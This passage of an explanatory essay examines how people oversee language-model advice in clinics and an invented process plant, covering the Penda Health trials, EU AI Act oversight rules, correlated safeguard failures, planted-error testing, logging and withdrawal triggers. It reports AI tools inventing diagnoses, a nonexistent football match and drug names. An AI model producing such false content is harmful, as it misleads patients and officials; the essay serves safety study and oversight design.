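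Siddique cites measured evidence only on related questions. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Another study tested four leading models on a standard hazard analysis for process plants, and only 19 to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. Neither result shows how far a model's list narrows an engineer's own search. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement.

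The mechanisms are plausible and fit the research on automation bias, but the case against reviewing a model's list also depends on how good the list is. If the language model found 85% of hazards, the same review would bring the total to 86% under Siddique's other assumptions. Better models could therefore make this arrangement acceptable on average, though the engineer would still be least likely to find the hazards that the model missed.

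### A model that checks the clinician

The best evidence in favour comes from clinics where the person works before the model does. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool there called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

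The clinician types an entry into the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. When the clinician leaves that field, the model reviews the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. The clinician then decides whether to change the entry.

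Penda had tried a version that clinicians had to consult by pressing a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The automatic version went to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, 57 people in total. For their 49 colleagues, the model ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The two groups' visits add up to 39,579, though the study's abstract gives 39,849.

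A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in all four categories:

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9 to 40.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0 to 18.8% |
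| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9 to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8 to 18.3% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. This is a substantial gain for a tool that returns comments in under three seconds on average, but raters still found a treatment error in almost half of visits.

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much its involvement could have influenced the results, but an independent test is still needed.

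Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Visits with AI Consult took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

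### How Penda got clinicians to respond

At first the tool had little effect on treatment. In the first month, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both in the AI group and in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Slow responses and unreliable display explain part of this. Penda then fixed the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and coached people individually. It also showed clinicians their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

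This probably helped patients, because the alerts were informative. When the final alert on the diagnosis was red, raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 21% when it was green. But more than half of the visits with a red alert had no such error. One clinician complained of red alerts for injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. That clinician's rate under Penda's measure gets worse each time they correctly keep the injection despite a red alert.

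Korom and colleagues describe the ranking as a positive social incentive and don't report that anyone suffered for a poor score. Still, a plant that copied the ranking for P-12 would weaken the fifth condition. The plant could avoid this by having an engineer review a sample of rejected alerts and counting only the unjustified rejections.

Green alerts also need attention, because raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment alert was green. A clinician who reads green as "checked and correct" may make the omission errors that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

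### The later trial

A trial designed around patient outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Three of the authors work for Penda, and none lists OpenAI as an employer.

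Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no significant benefit, and its results make a large benefit unlikely but are compatible with a small one. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier study, which ended only four days before, and kept what they had learned.

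The AI group again had better notes, and experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge its diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), accurately describes these ratings but could lead a reader to expect healthier patients.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and rejected 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians rejected too few alerts to account for all the unjustified responses, so many of these must have been cases in which they followed good advice only in part.

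This trial gave clinicians no incentive to comply, and they clearly felt free to refuse. The panel judged that they refused too often. So being free to refuse doesn't guarantee good judgement, and a low rate of agreement with a model is weak evidence that people are checking it well.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which the arrangement worked. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. The evidence came from the child's heart, which the specialist could examine without the tool. For P-12, the equivalent would be an alert that prompts somebody to read the gauge.

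### Ways to protect a person's judgement

A plant can try to protect independent judgement through the order of work, through a second person, or through regular tests. Five designs are worth comparing:

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the advice | The model can't frame the first judgement | People may write a token answer | Favourable results at Penda, but no comparison with other orders |
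| A second reader without the advice | A judgement that the model can't influence | Doubles the work and withholds useful warnings | Theory |
| Forced opening of sources | Puts the original text on the screen | Opening a document isn't reading it | Only indirect, from Penda's red alerts |
| Planted errors | Measures how often people catch mistakes | A planted error could reach the equipment | Used in trials to measure bias, not as a routine safeguard |
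| Practice without the tool | Maintains skill | Doesn't cure complacency | No direct test, and mixed signs about skill |

Having people decide before they see the model's advice has the best support. Siddique also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice, significantly reduced over-reliance. At Penda, clinicians entered their own diagnosis before the model commented on it. But Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so we can't tell from their study how much the order contributed.

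Recording the first decision also lets the plant measure the effect of advice in two ways:

$$\text{harm}=\frac{\text{right decisions abandoned after wrong advice}}{\text{right decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{help}=\frac{\text{wrong decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong decisions followed by right advice}}$$

The harm rate is how often a supervisor abandons a correct judgement when the model is wrong, and the help rate is how often they correct a wrong judgement when the model is right. A supervisor who always follows the model scores 100% on both, and one who never changes their mind scores zero on both. The goal for the plant is a low harm rate and a high help rate. A simple rate of agreement with the model doesn't separate the two.

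The plant has to hide both the model's advice and the first person's decision from a second reader until the reader has written their own. Because this doubles the work, it suits temporary deviations like the one for P-12 better than routine questions. Withholding advice also carries a risk. At Penda, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The model had silently logged several red alerts that recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The plant should therefore show the second reader the advice after they record a judgement and before anything irreversible happens.

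The citation-trust experiment showed that people seldom open a source unprompted. Software can easily force them to, but Penda's experience suggests that a compulsory click achieves little by itself. The red windows made almost no difference until the coaching began, although early faults in the display make this hard to judge. A plant could ask the operator to type in the stop limit and the reason P-13 is unavailable from the documents. The operator would then at least have to read the relevant lines, but someone would have to test whether this improves decisions.

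In a planted-error test, the plant puts a known mistake into the system's advice and records whether the operator notices. It should do this in a simulator, or withdraw the advice as soon as someone accepts it. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If supervisors catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The errors should also include omissions, such as a missing reference to TI-31, because omissions are much harder to spot than false numbers.

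Practice without the tool is meant to preserve skill. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode it. The earlier Penda study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the model's first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what kind of note avoids a red alert. Switching the tool off for some weeks and having physicians examine the same patients would distinguish between the two explanations.

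### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation;
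- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds a duty for organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Together the two articles cover some of the five conditions much better than others:

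| Condition | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The ability to override the output, and authority for the overseer |
| Separate evidence | Correct interpretation of the output, but no separate source |
| Time | No explicit requirement, though "support" could include it |
| Skill | Competence and training |
| No penalty | Nothing explicit |

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is sensible, but Parasuraman and Manzey found this kind of measure inadequate. A supervisor who understands the bias may still have only two minutes to decide and only the model's own summary to go on.

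The Act's defenders can point out that a provider doesn't control a plant's staffing or its monthly scores. They can also argue that Article 14 already requires the overseer to have enough time and evidence, because oversight isn't "effective" without them. That reading is reasonable, but the Act leaves its adoption to regulators, standards bodies and courts. A plant can comply with every explicit item on the list and still have a supervisor who signs whatever the system proposes. The P-12 adviser might also fall outside these duties if its provider successfully argues that it only does preparatory work for a human assessment.

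Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule doesn't require either person to work without seeing the system's match.

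## How the safeguards fail together, and how to test them

The supervisor's signature is the last of several safeguards, which can fail together even when each works as designed. Suppose a clerk enters 1 June 2027 instead of 1 June 2026 as both the end date of revision 7 and the start date of revision 8. The dates still match, so the nightly check for gaps and overlaps finds nothing, and the filter treats revision 7 as in force. When the operator asks about P-12, the system answers that the pump may keep running at 2.6 bar because the stop limit is 2.5 bar.

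| Safeguard | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation check | Step 4.2 exists and the quotation matches | Pass |
| Support check | The passage fully supports the claim | Pass |
| Abstention | The passage answers the question | No reason to abstain |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs give the same limit | High confidence |
| Conflict check | At 2.6 bar, revision 7 doesn't require a stop, so it agrees with TI-31 | No conflict |
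| No connection to the pump | P-12 is already running, so the advice needs no action | No protection |
| Reviewer who opens the link | The screen shows a limit of 2.5 bar | Agreement |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Seven safeguards that all depend on the same date give little protection, like two standby pumps that share one power cable. The wrong revision also hides the real conflict between OP-114 and TI-31, so nobody calls the shift supervisor, who would have set a minimum pressure.

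Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal how they fail together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis is more suitable because it is a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working correctly. Zafar and colleagues applied it to language models in safety-critical processes and found risks both in how the models behave and in how people work with them.

### Counting the errors that survive

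An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the person at the end. Operators ask 10,000 questions, and for 300 of them the system works from a wrong source. It abstains on half of these, so 150 wrong answers reach a person. If the person catches 90% of them, 15 survive. If the person catches 40%, 90 survive. In general, the number of surviving errors is

$$E=N\,p\,(1-a)(1-c),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p$ the share with a wrong source, $a$ the share of those on which the system abstains, and $c$ the share of the remaining wrong answers that the person catches. Even 90 errors are less than 1% of all questions, so a vendor could describe the worse result as "99.1% safe".

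The formula is correct only if $a$ and $c$ are measured on questions with a wrong source. In Setiawan's tests, small models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing but 41.6% when it was misleading. A plant that tested abstention only with missing documents would expect at most nine of the 300 questions to get an answer. With misleading passages, it would get about 125 answers, and about 79 of them would repeat the false detail.

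The safeguards may also catch the same errors. Suppose half of the 300 errors are obvious, such as a passage about the wrong pump, and half are subtle, such as an old limit for the right pump. The person catches 90% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones. Without abstention, 105 errors get past the person, 15 obvious and 90 subtle. If the system abstains on all the obvious ones, 90 still get past. Abstention halves the number of wrong answers that reach the person but reduces the number that get past by only 14%, because the person would have caught most of the obvious errors anyway.

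One bad document can also cause the same error many times. If the mistyped date affects 60 of the 300 questions, every shift gets the same wrong limit for P-12, and operators who compare their answers will find that they agree.

### Cases in which a person stood in between

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London patient in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI tool called Annie produced a summary for his medical record that didn't mention tonsillitis. Instead, it listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". He was later invited to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of this record.

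The second premise, that documents support every statement, failed. But the reviewer had done what the fifth premise requires. According to an NHS representative, the person checking the summary noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The NHS called this a one-off human error. An NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable if the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate.

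Both may be right, but the case also shows a weakness in the calculation above, because an error can remain even after someone catches it. The software could have prevented this by not filing the original once someone started editing it. A nurse eventually questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, where the patient could say he wasn't diabetic.

The first premise failed in the West Midlands. The police had to advise a safety group on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham in November 2025. A police report of 24 October cited a 2023 match against West Ham as the club's previous match in the UK, but that match never took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee attributed the reference to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

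Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) recounts that the chief constable had told MPs an officer first looked in the system football officers normally use and found nothing relevant. If so, the approved source gave the officer no reason to believe the match had taken place, and the answer came from an unapproved tool. The same risk arises when an approved system abstains and the user turns to an unapproved tool for an answer.

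The false match didn't cause the original decision, because the group had already advised on 16 October that the fans be banned. But the group's chair intended to use the later report for a completely new assessment. Cooke found that some of the report's material had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, so nobody had properly validated it. Most of the errors he lists have no known connection to AI. For example, the report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed at an earlier match in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. That bias may also explain why nobody questioned the false match, though he doesn't make that connection.

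The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), is investigating five people over the ban. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not made findings on these allegations.

More recent cases come from AI scribes in English hospitals and surgeries. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports two. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the scribe left out "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. In the other, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. In both cases, the second premise failed first. If a clinician reviewed the text, as the usual arrangement requires, the fifth failed too.

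These cases come from *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, which collected 44 stories through a self-selecting survey. Some patients noticed errors that professionals had missed. One of these patients, who was also a health professional, found a misdiagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. The survey can't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

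There seem to be no public reports of comparable incidents in nuclear plants or aviation. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) listed a single enforcement case in March, over poor maintenance of an emergency feedwater pump, with no mention of AI. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such incidents don't happen. If an operator damaged P-12 after reading a wrong answer from a model, the public notice might mention only the procedure the operator broke.

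### A test that every approved product passed

Test results are of little use if the buyer ignores them when scoring suppliers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes. The procurement agency gave each supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes. Every approved product made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

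The products were approved because accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points, with no minimum for accuracy, so a supplier could score zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still reach 437. The suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they had to attest that they hadn't edited the notes.

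Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that officials replied that doctors must review the notes, and that nobody had reported harm to the patients of the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes. But the auditor found that the software didn't require doctors to confirm their review. The absence of reports is also weak evidence of safety, since someone would have to notice the harm and trace it to the scribe. The results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research institute, and the products may have improved since then.

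### Questions and scores

A plant can avoid these faults by choosing difficult questions and scoring each part separately. Much of the programme below is engineering judgement, because few of its parts have been tested with language models in plants. In their survey of network operations, Bilal and colleagues similarly distinguish between evidence that a check works in conventional systems and evidence that a language model has used it successfully.

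Random questions aren't enough. If 3% of questions have a wrong source, a test with 200 random questions will include only about six of them. The plant therefore has to create the difficult cases in a copy of the system:

| Test | Example for P-12 | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn revision | An unregistered copy of revision 7 is in the index | Answers from revision 8 |
| Missing source | OP-114 is missing from the index | Reports that it found no procedure in force |
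| Planted conflict | A new test instruction forbids starting P-13 for another reason | Shows both instructions and who decides |
| Reworded query | "Twelve's seal water is sagging, do I trip it?" | Finds the same passages as for the formal question |

Testers should pair each altered case with an ordinary one to find out when the model abstains needlessly. Someone outside the development team should write the questions and keep some of them secret.

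Every response gets four scores. Retrieval is correct if the search found every passage that an expert marked. Support is correct if the passages back every claim. Abstention is correct if the system declined what it should have declined and answered the rest. Action is correct if the proposed step is acceptable in the plant's current state. If the search misses TI-31 and the system replies "stop P-12, see step 4.2", the response passes on support and fails on the other three. The plant should keep the four scores separate, as ADMITBench does, and set a minimum for each.

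The plant also has to keep the four scores for each question together, because the averages don't show whether failures overlap. Suppose the system scores 95% on each measure. If the failures all fall on different questions, 20% of responses contain one failure, but if they fall on the same questions, 5% of responses fail on all four measures. The plant should look most closely at responses that use the wrong passage, are fully supported by it and don't abstain, since these are the most likely to persuade a reviewer.

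Before the test starts, graders need written rules, including how to count findings. For example, the 618 findings in the scribe census by Fox and colleagues aren't 618 separate errors. One of the scribes also wrote two notes for each consultation, so its raw count can't be compared directly with the others'.

To estimate $p$, the plant can have an expert check the sources for a random sample of real questions. If 15 out of 500 had a wrong source, the true share is probably between 1.7% and 4.9%. Across this range alone, the expected number of surviving errors varies by a factor of almost three.

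### Trials with the people who will use it

Software tests can't measure $c$, the share of wrong answers that people catch. To measure it, operators and supervisors have to use the system in a simulator, with their usual time pressure and other tasks. Wrong answers planted in the test should be about as rare as real ones.

For example, 20 operators could each work through 100 questions over several weeks, with 40 planted errors among the 2,000 answers. If they catch 28, the catch rate is 70%, and the true rate is probably between 53% and 83%. Of the 150 wrong answers in the calculation, about 45 would go uncaught, but the number could be anywhere from 25 to 70. The range is wider if a few operators account for most of the misses.

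The trial should count an error as caught only if the final record or action is correct. By this standard, the reviewer in the diabetes case missed the error. The trial also needs a comparison group without the system, and it should count correct answers that people rejected. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) treats both unwarranted rejection and over-reliance as risks in engineering safety-critical systems.

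Some uses need a smaller trial than this one. Thomas and Wagner classify uses by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how easily people can observe that output. An assistant that finds part numbers would need much less testing than one that proposes what to do about P-12. When a use changes, perhaps because operators start asking the parts assistant about operating limits, the plant has to classify it again.

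### Repeating the tests after a change

The results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, index and documents that the plant tested. Any change to one of them can affect the others, but a plant that repeated everything after each corrected telephone number would soon stop testing. The extent of the tests can depend on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | All questions and a short trial with users |
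| Prompt | All questions, since the wording affects support, abstention and action |
| Encoder, index or splitting of documents | Retrieval for all questions, then the other scores wherever the passages changed |
| One document | Questions about that document and its equipment, and the comparison with related instructions |

A new model can have a higher total score than the old one and still introduce serious errors. Suppose the old model answers 460 of 500 questions correctly and the new one answers 470. The new model may have corrected 30 answers and made 20 others wrong. If those 20 include every question about temporary instructions, the plant should keep the old model. An engineer therefore has to read each answer that changed from right to wrong.

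A supplier may update a model without notice and keep its name, so the plant should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one and require notice of updates in the contract. The plant can also run the same 50 questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. This won't detect a subtle change, but it should show whether the model has suddenly stopped abstaining.

Even a version that passes can be introduced on one shift first, while the others keep the old version. Bilal and colleagues describe the same practice for online services, where a change first goes to a small part of the system and specified triggers reverse it. To fully restore the old version, the plant must keep its index and prompt as well as its model. Bilal and colleagues also propose an "assurance contract", which ties each level of autonomy to its permitted tools, required evidence, independent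 checks, rollback duties and audit requirements. They point out that writing these duties down doesn't enforce them.

### Logs that allow a replay

After an incident, an investigator has to find out what the operator saw and where it came from. The West Midlands case shows how difficult this is without a log. According to Birmingham Live, the chief constable gave three explanations for the false match. He told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search. In a letter released on 14 January, he wrote that he had learned it came from Copilot, and that he had honestly believed his earlier explanation.

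Cooke found wider problems with the force's records. An officer threw away his handwritten notes of a meeting with the Dutch police after turning them into an email, and inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch police had told him. Other officers made records long after the events.

For each answer about P-12, the log needs to hold:

- the question, the time and the user's role;
- the versions of the model, prompt and index, with their settings;
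- the full text and revision of every passage in the prompt;
- the register entries and plant readings at that moment, such as 2.6 bar;
- the model's raw output, the result of each check and the final screen;
- which sources the operator opened, what they decided and what they filed.

The log has to store the answer itself, because rerunning the question may produce a different one, and the supplier may have retired the model. A rerun is still useful for finding out whether the fault recurs. Investigators can use the log to check whether the wrong limit was already in the prompt, but not to find out why the model produced the wording it did.

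The log also helps the plant correct errors that have already spread. Once someone finds the mistyped date, an engineer can search the log for every answer that used revision 7 after 1 June 2026 and contact the operators who received those answers. The equivalent in the London case would have been to trace the false diabetes entry everywhere it had gone, including to the screening service. But access to the log needs limits so that managers can't use it to penalise people for disagreeing with the system.

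### From optional tool to habit

A plant may introduce the system as an optional aid and find a year later that nobody works without it. This reliance can let more errors through even if the software stays the same. Suppose the system gives 150 wrong answers. If operators catch 90% of them, they miss 15, but if a year of mostly correct answers has lowered their catch rate to 40%, they miss 90.

Management may not know how staff use AI. On 6 January the chief constable told MPs, "We do not use AI", although a Copilot search had already put a false match into an official report. Ontario's auditor found that Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site approved for the province's public servants, made up just 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025. The rest went to unapproved sites, so a log of the approved system would have covered only a small part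 of what they did. These are mostly office staff, and a control room may restrict internet access much more tightly.

The plant can watch for drift by tracking how often operators open the sources, how long they take to accept an answer, and how often they change a proposed plan. None of these measures is strong evidence alone, since an experienced operator may have good reasons to accept a familiar answer quickly. A steady fall in all three is a reason to repeat the trial with planted errors. The plant should also switch the system off for a shift from time to time. If the supervisor can't find TI-31, or has too few people to search the files by hand, the plant has come to depend on the system.

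### Conditions for withdrawal

The number of reported errors can't be the main trigger for switching the system off, because surviving errors are the ones nobody noticed. Reports may even fall when people stop checking. The plant needs triggers it can measure through audits, planted errors and automatic checks, and it should agree on them before the system goes into use. West Midlands Police began reviewing its use of AI and its policy after the false match came to light, according to BBC News' *Police admit overstating Maccabi fan ban evidence*.

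For the invented plant, the conditions might be:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| An answer relies on a withdrawn revision | Block answers about that equipment and contact everyone who received one |
| The index hasn't copied the register for a day | Stop all answers and send operators to the register |
| The system misses a conflict involving safety equipment | Stop recommendations and plans, but continue to show documents |
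| Operators catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Require a second reader for every plan until a new trial |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the tested version, or switch the system off |
| Nobody can replay an answer after an incident | Switch the system off until logging works |

The 80% limit is an example, and each plant should set its own based on the harm an uncaught error could do. A small trial can fall below the limit by chance, but the plant loses less by adding a second reader for a few weeks than by waiting for more evidence.

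The duty engineer should be able to switch the system off at night without asking the manager who bought it. Before it is switched back on, someone has to find the cause, add the case to the test questions and repeat the relevant tests, and a person who isn't responsible for the system's budget has to approve the restart.
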